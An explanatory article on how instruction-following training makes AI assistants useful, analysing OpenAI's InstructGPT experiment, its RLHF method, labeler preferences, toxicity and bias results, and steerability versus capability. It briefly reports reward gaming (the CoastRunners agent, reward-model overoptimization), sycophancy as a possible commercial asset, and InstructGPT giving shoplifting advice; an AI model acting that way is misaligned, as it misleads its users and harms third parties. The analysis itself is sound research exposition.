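# Instruction-following and steerability as the source of AI assistants' usefulness

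## What does it mean for an AI assistant to follow instructions?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that takes requests in ordinary language and acts on them, by writing an answer, a summary or a piece of code, or by operating other software. Each runs on a language model, a statistical system that computes which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next, given the text so far. A language model that has had only its first and largest round of training, on web pages, books and code, is called a base model. That round doesn't specifically prepare it to act as an assistant. Companies add that behaviour through further training, much of which is called alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people want, or what they ought to want.

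Instruction-following means doing the task set in a prompt (the text a user types in), within the limits given there. For example, a request for a two-paragraph summary in French sets one task and two limits, length and language. Steerability is broader. It is how far and how reliably a user or developer can change a model's behaviour by telling it what they want. If people use assistants mainly because they are easy to direct, then at least one kind of alignment work earns money, and companies need no outside pressure to do it. It is much less clear whether this is true of other kinds of alignment work.

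### Continuing a text and doing a task

A base model can fail at a request that looks simple. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compares two models' outputs for the same prompt: "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, a base model, produced four similar requests instead of an answer, asking for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions, wrote that "people went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", and that they sent the pictures back for everyone to see.

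GPT-3's output is a reasonable continuation of the prompt, though it answers it poorly. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* that the base model's output is a guess at how the text would continue on a random web page. On such a page, a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old could easily be one item in a list of exercises, followed by another exercise. The prompt had not made an explanation the most likely continuation, so the failure does not show that GPT-3 lacked the facts about the moon landing.

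Users could work around this with a few-shot prompt. Someone who wanted the explanation from GPT-3 could write two questions with their answers, then a third question with no answer, so that an answer became the natural continuation. This works, but the user has to learn how the model behaves.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the problem as a mismatch between the objective of predicting the next word of a web page and the objective to "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely." The second objective includes helpfulness and safety as well as obedience.

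### How a base model becomes an assistant

OpenAI's procedure for InstructGPT had three steps, and it serves well as a plain model of how such training works.

Training a model to follow instructions began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example answers that people write or choose. OpenAI hired about 40 labelers, people paid to write, compare or rate model answers, and built a set of about 13,000 prompts with answers for the model to imitate. The model still learns to predict the next word, but it now trains on good responses to requests instead of whatever the web contains. The weakness of SFT is that examples show a model what to do but seldom what to avoid.

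Comparisons supply some of what examples leave out. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The gap between two answers' numbers gives the predicted chance that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B:

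P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a labeler will prefer either one is 50%. If one scores a point higher, its chance is about 73%, and with a two-point lead it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the labelers' choices as well as possible.

In the last step, the assistant-in-training writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI also subtracted a penalty when the model drifted far from its fine-tuned starting point, because the reward model only approximates human judgement and training without such a limit can produce poor text that still scores well. This use of human comparisons to steer training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

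Users take no direct part in the scoring. Labelers read a stranger's prompt and infer what the stranger wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this inference could be wrong. They wrote that the model had absorbed the preferences of the labelers, of the researchers who wrote the labeling guidelines, and of the OpenAI customers who supplied most of the prompts. The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. A customer building a product might want people to spend as long as possible on it, even though those people may not want to.

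Training sets a model's general habits. For a particular job, developers add a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. An airline might write that the assistant handles bookings, answers briefly and does not discuss other airlines. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested a forerunner of the system prompt in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They placed fourteen invented conversations, 4,600 words in total, before each exchange with a language model. In these conversations, an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. This was enough to make the model behave like an assistant. It also often avoided harmful behaviour, although none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a request.

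A system prompt can conflict with what the user asks for. For example, a passenger may ask the airline's assistant for a rival's fares even though the airline's instructions rule this out. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, settles such cases with a "chain of command". Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that platform-wide rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Under this order the airline's restriction holds, so a well-behaved assistant can disappoint its user by following the developer's instructions.

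### Four things "aligned" can mean

Two years before InstructGPT, Iason Gabriel of DeepMind distinguished six possible targets of alignment in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020): instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and values. He argued that nearly all of them were unsatisfactory.

Instructions can go wrong when they are followed too literally. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. Gabriel gives the example of an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It circled endlessly collecting points and never finished the race. GPT-3's failure on the moon landing came at an earlier stage, since it never attempted the request. Following people's intentions avoids much of this problem. An agent that understood what people mean would not wreck the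 house while doing a chore. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Axios that AI should follow its operators' intentions, "stated and unstated". But those intentions can be based on bad information, and sometimes people intend harm.

Revealed preferences are what a person's behaviour shows they want. Gabriel raised a technical and a moral difficulty with using them. Many different sets of goals fit the same behaviour, so we can't reliably infer which goals a person has, and what people choose is often a bad guide to what is good for them. People choose things that hurt them, out of ignorance or addiction. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious, and people who have had little may learn to want less. Asking instead what someone would want if rational and well informed removes the mistakes, but such a person can still wish others harm.

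A person's interests are what is good for them whether or not they ask for it, such as health, security, education, autonomy and relationships. An assistant that served its user's interests would not help them self-harm, but it might help them steal, because theft can be in the thief's interest. Gabriel therefore turned to values, meaning what the agent morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or a society. This led him to the problem he considered central, which was finding principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair.

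Four of these distinctions are enough for asking what customers reward: doing what the user said, doing what the user meant, serving the user's interests, and respecting everyone else's. The list omits preferences because they are what a market records. A subscription or a return visit reveals a preference, so Gabriel's doubts about revealed preferences apply here too. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it. Commercial success likewise shows what people chose, but we need separate evidence to tell whether the choice did them any good.

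Suppose a café owner asks an assistant to write a five-star review of the café that sounds as if a customer wrote it. An assistant that follows the literal request writes a paragraph of praise in a customer's voice. It might praise a garden terrace that the café does not have, because nothing in the request rules that out. The owner meant a review fit to post, so an assistant that follows the intention asks about the menu, mentions only real dishes and avoids phrases that sound like advertising. This second assistant is much more useful to the owner, and it also produces a more convincing fake review.

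A fake review is against the owner's interests, because review sites take down fakes and may penalise the business, and in some countries the practice is illegal. An assistant serving those interests would explain this and offer to draft a card inviting real customers to leave reviews. If nobody would ever find out, the fake would serve the owner's interests, at least the financial ones. But it would still mislead diners choosing where to eat and take customers from the honest café across the road. An assistant that respects those people would decline, even if the owner clearly asked for a fake review, meant it and would gain from it.

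Most writing on AI assistants uses a different, shorter list. Askell and colleagues called an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for missing details and ideally suggests a better request when the original is badly conceived. An honest assistant gives accurate information, does not overstate its abilities, and is calibrated, so the claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory output, refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care with sensitive advice.

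These three words do not correspond one-to-one to the four senses. "Helpful" covers what the user said, what the user meant and part of the user's interests. "Honest" mostly concerns what the assistant tells its own user, so "harmless" covers the fake review, which deceives the diners rather than the owner. Askell and colleagues expected the criteria to conflict and described good behaviour as a compromise between them.

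Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when training InstructGPT, but asked labelers to reverse that priority in the final evaluations, because truthfulness and harmlessness were what the researchers really cared about. They said they were aligning the models with the user's inferred intention, a target they chose "for simplicity", citing Gabriel. In most cases the resulting models followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm, and OpenAI acknowledged that training for obedience could make misuse easier. Aligning a model with one user can therefore work against other people's interests. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observed that research had tended to focus on alignment with a single human operator, and contrasted this with a richer ideal of "social value alignment". Later sections call these direct and social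 alignment.

### What alignment costs, and two claims about what it earns

An alignment tax is the loss of ability, or the extra money or time, that comes from aligning a model. OpenAI worried that if alignment makes a model worse at tasks people care about, fewer people will adopt the technique. Alignment can also add value, which makes the tax negative. Askell and colleagues, who wrote of "taxes/bonuses", tested models with and without their long prompt. On two sets of Python programming problems, the prompt made small models markedly worse and made models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) noticeably better. On Lambada, a language-prediction test, it lowered scores slightly at every size. They warned that heavier interventions than a prompt might reduce performance more. A company also cares about the customers it loses or gains through alignment,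 which no test measures.

The broad claim is that alignment work pays for itself, because people prefer helpful, honest and harmless assistants, which bring in enough users and revenue to cover the expense. The narrow claim is that customers pay only for obedience, meaning an assistant that does what they said and what they meant, and that the rest of alignment work earns nothing or loses money. If the broad claim is true, competition pushes companies towards safer systems. Under the narrow claim, it pushes them to build systems that obey people with bad aims as well as good ones, and the rest of alignment work depends on companies' consciences or the law.

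Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a far larger GPT-3, which is consistent with both claims. Much of the evidence that people usually cite is also consistent with both, because the parts of alignment often occur together. If a model invents a clause when summarising a contract, the summary is untruthful and also fails as a summary. A buyer who pays for a model that invents less may care about truth, or may only want the job done.

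Evidence can separate the broad claim from the narrow one only where obedience conflicts with the other parts, as it does when a user makes a harmful request. The broad claim predicts that users will stay with an assistant that refuses such requests, or even prefer it, while the narrow claim predicts that users who make them will move to one that complies. The count has to exclude refusals of harmless requests, or over-refusals, because both claims predict that users dislike them. The claims also differ on unwelcome truths. If someone shows an assistant a weak business plan, the broad claim predicts that an accurate assessment will bring that person back. The narrow claim predicts that a flattering one will, which would make sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, a commercial asset.

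Limits on what an assistant may do are harder to interpret as evidence. When a firm pays for software that stays within its permissions, it is paying for obedience to its own instructions, which fits the narrow claim. Paying for restraint that protects outsiders and somewhat disadvantages the firm would support the broad claim.

Ability is also a rival explanation for both claims. People may choose an assistant because it knows more, reasons better or is free, and the training that made it polite may have little to do with their choice. The cleanest test would give real users two versions of the same model, at the same price, that differ in only one part of alignment, and measure how many users of each version stay. Labelers' votes are weaker evidence because labelers are paid to compare answers and give up nothing by their choice. Market shares reflect real choices, but competing products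 also differ in ability, price and publicity.

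## What did the InstructGPT experiment find?

The InstructGPT experiment is close to a clean test of OpenAI's further training, which used human examples and comparisons. At each of three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters), InstructGPT and GPT-3 have the same architecture and original training, and differ only in that further training. The experiment is a weaker test of whether instruction-following makes assistants useful, because the further training changed several parts of alignment at once and labelers rather than customers chose between the answers.

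### An earlier experiment on summaries

OpenAI had already tried RLHF on a single task, summarising Reddit posts, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). Researchers usually trained summarisation models to imitate human summaries and graded them with ROUGE, a score based on overlapping words. A summary can resemble a human one and score well on ROUGE but still be poor, so Stiennon and colleagues asked people to compare summaries, trained a reward model to predict their choices, and trained the summariser to score highly on it.

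Well before InstructGPT, a small OpenAI model trained with human feedback had beaten a larger one trained without it at writing summaries. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for the larger model, which had only imitated examples. The larger model had 12 billion parameters, according to OpenAI's post *Learning to summarize with human feedback*.

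Length explains part of this, because the feedback models wrote longer summaries and labelers tended to prefer longer ones. Stiennon and colleagues also found that, past a certain point, training for a higher reward model score led to summaries that people liked less.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) was the first open reproduction of the summarisation results. It used the openly available Pythia models and found that the gains from feedback grew with model size. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the InstructGPT experiment as closely. Ouyang and colleagues stated in the checklist accompanying the peer-reviewed version of their paper that they had not included the code and data needed to reproduce the main results.

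### Prompts and rankings

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to almost anything a customer might type. Their three training sets contained about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts.

| Stage | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | Example answers |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | Rankings of four to nine answers |
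| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Labelers wrote most of the first set because OpenAI needed plain instructions to start with, and customers seldom sent them to GPT-3. Many of the 11,295 prompts share the same instruction, because a labeler would often write one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers made many prompts from it by picking different examples each time.

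The customers' prompts came from people using an early InstructGPT in the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. OpenAI had released this version, which had supervised fine-tuning only, in January 2021. The researchers took at most about 200 prompts from any one customer and kept the customers in the test set out of the training sets. In the reward-model set, 45.6% of customers' prompts asked the model to write something, such as a story or an advertisement, 12.4% were open questions, and 11.2% were requests for ideas.

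The labelers, whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI, supplied the example answers and the rankings. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers trained a single reward model with 6 billion parameters on these pairs and used it for all three sizes of InstructGPT. Training made the following quantity as small as possible:

loss(θ) = −(1 / C(K,2)) · E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

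Here x is a prompt, y_w is the answer the labeler ranked higher (the winner) and y_l is the one ranked lower. The reward model's score for an answer is r_θ(x, y), where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability, using the formula from the previous section, and E is an average over the labelers' comparisons. K is the number of answers ranked, and C(K,2) is the number of pairs they make. Dividing by C(K,2) stops a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

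If the reward model scores the response the labeler preferred one point above the other, it assigns that preference a 73% probability, and the loss for the pair is 0.31. If it scores the preferred response one point below, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training therefore changes the scores most where the reward model scored the rejected response far above the preferred one.

### What the final training maximised

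In the last stage, an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the assistant to make this quantity as large as possible:

objective(φ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) − β · log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ · E[ log π_RL(x) ]

The symbol φ stands for the parameters of the assistant in training. π_RL(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x, and π_SFT(y|x) is the same probability for the supervised fine-tuned model this stage started from. The first average runs over customers' prompts and the assistant's answers to them. In the second average, x is ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data.

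The objective has three parts. The first, r_θ(x, y), is the reward model's score. The part with β penalizes drift away from the fine-tuned model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. OpenAI used 0.02. Suppose the assistant makes each fragment of a 100-fragment answer twice as likely as the fine-tuned model did. The logarithm of the ratio is about 69, so the penalty is about 1.4 points, and a smaller gain in reward would not offset it. Labelers gave the best ratings to models trained with β at around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor ratings to those trained with β at 0 or 2. The poor result at 0 fits what Stiennon and colleagues had found about optimizing too strongly against the reward model.

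The γ term rewards the assistant for continuing to predict ordinary text well. OpenAI added it because feedback training had lowered scores on some public benchmarks, and set γ to 27.8. "InstructGPT" usually means the version trained with this term.

InstructGPT's training objective had no separate term for truthfulness or for harm to others. These could affect the assistant only through the labelers' examples and rankings, and OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling the training data.

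### Which answers labelers preferred

In the main test, labelers compared answers to prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of cases (±3 points).

That comparison put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because experienced users didn't give it bare instructions. Ouyang and colleagues also tested it with a few-shot prompt. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for an opening text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and the team used the one that led to the highest reward model score. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with this prompt 71% of the time, plus or minus 4 points.

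The researchers also compared InstructGPT with two versions of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, one fine-tuned on about a million examples from FLAN and the other on about as many from T0. FLAN and T0 are collections of public language tasks, such as classification and question answering, that other research groups had rewritten as instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version in 78% of cases and to the T0 version in 79% (both ±4 points). On a seven-point quality scale, the FLAN and T0 versions scored about the same as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, and lower than the model with supervised fine-tuning alone.

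Training a model to follow instructions was therefore not enough to make labelers prefer it. Ouyang and colleagues thought the kind of task mattered. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Public datasets favour tasks that a program can mark, and open-ended writing rarely has a single correct answer. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on requests from its customers, but also on human rankings, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. However, the supervised model, which was trained without rankings, also beat FLAN and T0, which suggests that the requests and example answers mattered even without rankings.

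### How much of the gap a good prompt closed

Differences between win rates are easier to compare in log-odds than in percentages, because a 10-point rise from 50% to 60% is a smaller step than one from 89% to 99%. The log-odds of a win rate p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), so 50% becomes 0, and equal steps in log-odds correspond to equal differences in the reward model's scores.

Labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, which gives log-odds of ln(85/15), or 1.73. They preferred it to GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt 71% of the time, which gives ln(71/29), or 0.90. We can subtract these if labelers' choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, in which each system has a single strength and the difference between two strengths gives the log-odds of winning. The prompt then raised GPT-3's strength by 0.84 (calculated before rounding), which is 48% of the gap between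 plain GPT-3 and InstructGPT. On the same assumption, labelers would have preferred GPT-3 with the prompt to GPT-3 without it about 70% of the time.

So two hours of searching for a prompt, with no training, closed about half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. If both percentages are off by their full margins of error, the share could be anywhere from 28% to 64%.

The Bradley–Terry assumption matters even more for the experiment's best-known result, that labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues presented this result in a chart of win rates against a common baseline, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning. The small InstructGPT beat that baseline more often than the original GPT-3 did. The researchers gave head-to-head percentages for the 175-billion-parameter models, but not for the small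 InstructGPT against the large GPT-3.

Comparing models with a common baseline is a reasonable way to rank many of them with few comparisons, but it may not give the right margins between them. We can check this for the FLAN and T0 versions because labelers also compared them directly with InstructGPT. Against the baseline, InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons, the FLAN version 29.8% and the T0 version 26.8%. Under a Bradley–Terry model, those win rates predict that labelers would prefer InstructGPT to FLAN 87% of the time and to T0 88% of the time. In the direct comparisons, the figures were lower, at 78% and 79%.

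The indirect estimates ranked the models correctly but exaggerated the gaps between them. In log-odds, the actual gaps were only about two thirds as large as predicted, possibly because labelers could record ties, which the formula doesn't account for. So the small InstructGPT probably does rank above the large GPT-3, but the size of its lead is unknown. The value of the few-shot prompt is also an indirect estimate. If it shrinks by the same proportion, it falls from 0.84 to about 0.56, which is about a third of the gap rather than half, so the simple calculation may overstate how much a good prompt could help.

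### Following limits and inventing facts

Labelers also answered specific questions about each response. Compared with GPT-3, InstructGPT more often attempted the right task and kept to explicit limits such as "two paragraphs or less", and it used language better suited to a customer assistant. These results combine all three model sizes.

On closed tasks, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt (a summary of an article, for instance), InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3, in 21% of its answers compared with 41%. This is the largest gain in truthfulness that was measured by people rather than programs. As with the contract summary in the previous section, the gain is hard to distinguish from better instruction-following.

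TruthfulQA isolates truthfulness better. Its 817 short questions often invite a common mistake. When marked automatically, 25% of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 69% of InstructGPT's. Human raters found a much smaller difference, which Ouyang and colleagues called "small but significant". They thanked Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the test's creators, for pointing out that the automatic marking overstated the gains. In an earlier version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues had written that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In the peer-reviewed version, they wrote only that it did so "more often".

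The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was an exception, because human raters judged it slightly worse on TruthfulQA than GPT-3 of the same size. Labelers still ranked this model above the much larger GPT-3, so their preference did not come from an improvement on TruthfulQA.

### Toxicity, bias and theft

To measure toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues gave the models 5,000 sentence openings from a dataset called RealToxicityPrompts and had a program, the Perspective API, score the continuations. They ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be respectful, and with an instruction to be as offensive as possible. These are the average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, where a higher number means more toxic text:

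| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be maximally biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, the two models were equally toxic. An instruction to be respectful made InstructGPT less toxic but had no effect on GPT-3. An instruction to be offensive made both more toxic, InstructGPT far more so. Toxicity scores under the two instructions differed by 0.05 for GPT-3 and 0.20 for InstructGPT. At 6 billion parameters, the offensive instruction gave InstructGPT a score of 0.512, compared with 0.261 for GPT-3. Training had barely changed the model's toxicity without an instruction, but it had given users much more control over it, whether they wanted less or more.

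Human raters also found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 when the models were instructed to be respectful, and about as toxic without that instruction. They rated the model with only supervised fine-tuning the least toxic of all, but liked its continuations least. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was because the model wrote very short or broken continuations.

InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on bias. Ouyang and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and measured how evenly a model divided its probability between them. They used entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split and 0 when one sentence gets all the probability. On Winogender, a set of 120 such pairs about gender and occupations, GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. When the researchers instructed InstructGPT to be respectful, its score fell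 to 0.696, which counts as more bias. But the measure is crude, because a model that always picked the less stereotyped sentence would also score as biased. The researchers concluded only that the instructed model had become more certain of its choices.

One example in their paper shows how following instructions can make a model more dangerous. The prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 responded with more questions, as if continuing a list, including how to get away with murder and how to win back an ex-girlfriend. InstructGPT suggested several ways to avoid notice. GPT-3 was harmless here only because it didn't treat the prompt as a request, the same failure that made it useless on the moon landing prompt. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such answers occurred.

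### What "preferred" measured

The 85% result seems more impressive because OpenAI reversed its priorities for the final evaluation. The assistant had learned from rankings that put helpfulness first, and labelers still preferred it when they were supposed to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness.

OpenAI did, however, tell labelers to prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, except in high-stakes areas such as medical advice or loan applications. For borderline cases, it asked them which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

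The order of the criteria mattered only when they conflicted, which was rare. Only 0.4% of the prompts in the reward-model set contained an explicit safety limit, and 6.9% touched on sensitive content. Labelers marked whether each answer contained sexual or violent material, encouraged abuse or insulted a protected group. OpenAI described the rate of such answers as equally low for both models, and they were too rare to show a significant difference. Labelers had at first also judged whether an answer was potentially harmful, but the researchers dropped that question because it required too much guessing about what someone would do with the text.

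The 85% therefore mostly measures helpfulness on ordinary requests and, to a lesser extent, avoiding made-up information. It gives almost no information about whether people prefer an assistant that protects others from its user, because InstructGPT usually complied with harmful requests, so labelers rarely had to choose between a refusal and a helpful but harmful answer.

Labelers had to guess what customers wanted from the prompt alone, without knowing what the customer was building or who would read the result. In the test set, they marked the intent of 7.9% of prompts as unclear. One sample prompt in the paper reads, in full, "start with where". OpenAI asked labelers to skip the most confusing cases, which was sensible but also removed some of the hardest tests of whether a model understands what its user meant. To limit costs, OpenAI had only one labeler judge most comparisons.

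A labeler's standards can differ more systematically from a customer's. Someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed the factors involved, and finally conceded that the pumpkin might be destroyed. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because they had told labelers to reward modesty about what one knows, and the reward model had learned that preference and trained InstructGPT toward it. A customer who wanted a straight answer would have ranked the reply lower.

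Length may also have influenced the comparisons. It had inflated the results on summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues did not report correcting for it. They did tell labelers to mark down long, rambling answers, which may have limited the effect.

### Two checks on the result

The test prompts came mainly from people who were already using an instruction-following model and wrote their prompts to suit it, which favoured InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts customers had written for GPT-3. Many of these were texts to continue, such as a list of baby names that breaks off after "Theo". InstructGPT kept its lead, although its larger versions did slightly worse than before. This is good evidence that the preference for InstructGPT did not depend on a style of prompt that GPT-3 handled badly.

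OpenAI also checked whether the result depended on its choice of labelers. It had selected the original group partly for how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' own, with a rough cutoff at 75% agreement, so their preference for InstructGPT might reflect little more than the researchers' taste. OpenAI therefore hired a second group, who had not taken the screening test and had produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

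The researchers also divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four of them at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by people whose rankings they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices made by the group left out. The models had thus learned preferences that the labelers largely shared. However, the second set of labelers came from the same two hiring firms as the original set and did the same paid job, and neither set included customers deciding whether to come back.

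### "Who are we aligning to?"

Ouyang and colleagues used this question as a section title in their paper. They said they had shown that the method can align a model with one group of people for one use, but they did not claim to have chosen the right group.

Of the nineteen labelers who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. The customers were even less representative. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, so the early users came disproportionately from the company's social circle. The data also left out prompts from people using GPT-3 through other companies' finished products, because it was easier to get consent on the Playground.

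As evidence of what the market rewards, the experiment is limited to what a small group of paid labelers liked in answers to requests from early, self-selected customers. The interests of people who were affected by the answers but never used the model counted only if a labeler happened to consider them.

The researchers did not believe that better sampling would solve this. They wrote that it is impossible to train one system that fits everyone's preferences at once, or whose compromises everyone would accept. They suggested building models that different groups could adjust to their own values, but added that such models might still affect others in society who had no part in choosing those values.

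## Did the training make models more capable or easier to direct?

Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. The training may have taught the model something new, or it may have made the model do on request what it could already do with careful prompting. OpenAI took the second view, writing that one way to think of the process is that it "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompts alone. If that is right, customers who preferred InstructGPT were choosing it for its steerability rather than for new abilities.

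Ability here means the best a model can produce with a well-chosen prompt and as many attempts as it needs. Ability and steerability can improve separately, and some kinds of training have raised one while lowering the other.

### The argument from compute

The extra training used less than 2% of the compute and data of GPT-3's original training. OpenAI reasoned that this was too little to teach the model much.

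| Training run (175 billion parameters) | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, original training | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| InstructGPT | 60 | 1.65% |

A computer that needed 100 days to train GPT-3 would finish the supervised fine-tuning in about three hours and the InstructGPT run in about 40 hours. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that aligning existing models was then a better use of money than training larger ones, at least for their customers' language tasks.

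The figures show that the training took little compute. They are weaker evidence that it taught the models nothing new, because a little training can change a test score a great deal. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on a dataset of about 40,000 problems to raise the average score of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, from 1.2% to 14.6% on a set of mathematics tests. The model may have learned mathematics from those problems or only learned to use what it had picked up earlier, and we can't tell which from the amount of compute.

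Some sample answers that Ouyang and colleagues published bear on the question more directly. They asked both 175-billion-parameter models what a particular list was for in a short piece of code. The GPT-3 output they printed was a set of four multiple-choice options with no answer, but GPT-3 did answer the question in about half of its attempts. So GPT-3 had some ability to explain code, and a user who asked plainly had an even chance of seeing it. (InstructGPT's explanation was clear, though not quite correct.)

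Another prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story requests in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. More than 96% of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data was in English, so its French almost certainly came from GPT-3's original training, and its tendency to carry out requests came from the English examples. That tendency transferred imperfectly, since InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages. Both samples fit the unlocking account well, though the researchers picked these prompts to illustrate a point.

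### What GPT-3 lost

In its first form, RLHF also lowered the model's scores on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most sensible ending to a short passage (HellaSwag), and translating from French to English.

OpenAI mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the training, which reduced the performance losses on every dataset and lifted InstructGPT above GPT-3 on HellaSwag. InstructGPT still did worse than GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. A stronger penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model worked less well, because it significantly lowered the reward model's scores and never fully restored the results on DROP and SQuAD. OpenAI claimed in its announcement that "we don't have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities", which is a stronger claim than the paper supports.

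Ouyang and colleagues report that mixing the original pretraining text into the training recovered a good deal of the model's lost reading comprehension but made no large difference to which answers labelers preferred. Labelers were therefore not mainly rewarding the ability that reading comprehension tests measure.

The losses may also overstate the drop in ability, because benchmark scores depend on the form of an answer as well as its content. On the Lambada language test, Askell and colleagues found that formatting details changed scores much more than their long prompt did. They also suspected that the prompt made small models worse at programming by confusing them.

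These measurements describe models from 2021 and 2022. Researchers have since measured the reverse tradeoff, in which training for ability makes models harder to control. To measure it, they needed tests of control that did not rely on labelers' preferences.

### Checking instructions with a program

One solution is to set limits on a model's answer that a short program can check. IFEval, a test from 2023, works this way, and Fu and colleagues adapted the idea to mathematics. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 prompts. Each combines a maths problem, from primary-school to competition level, with one to three limits, such as a maximum length, a required language or a fixed closing phrase.

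Take a school problem: a train covers 60 kilometres in 45 minutes, so what is its average speed? Now add two limits of the kind MathIF uses, that the answer must contain exactly three bullet points and no commas. A program can check the first by counting the lines that start with an asterisk, and the second by searching for a comma. Suppose a model gives the correct speed, 80 kilometres an hour, in three bullet points, but starts the last one with "So," and a comma. It has met one limit out of two. Fu and colleagues score this in two ways:

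soft accuracy = (1/n) · Σ I(C_i)

hard accuracy = Π I(C_i)

n is the number of limits, and I(C_i) is 1 if the answer meets limit i and 0 if it does not. Soft accuracy is the share of limits met, in this case 0.5. Hard accuracy is the product of the I(C_i) values, so a single failure makes it 0. The correctness of the maths is scored separately.

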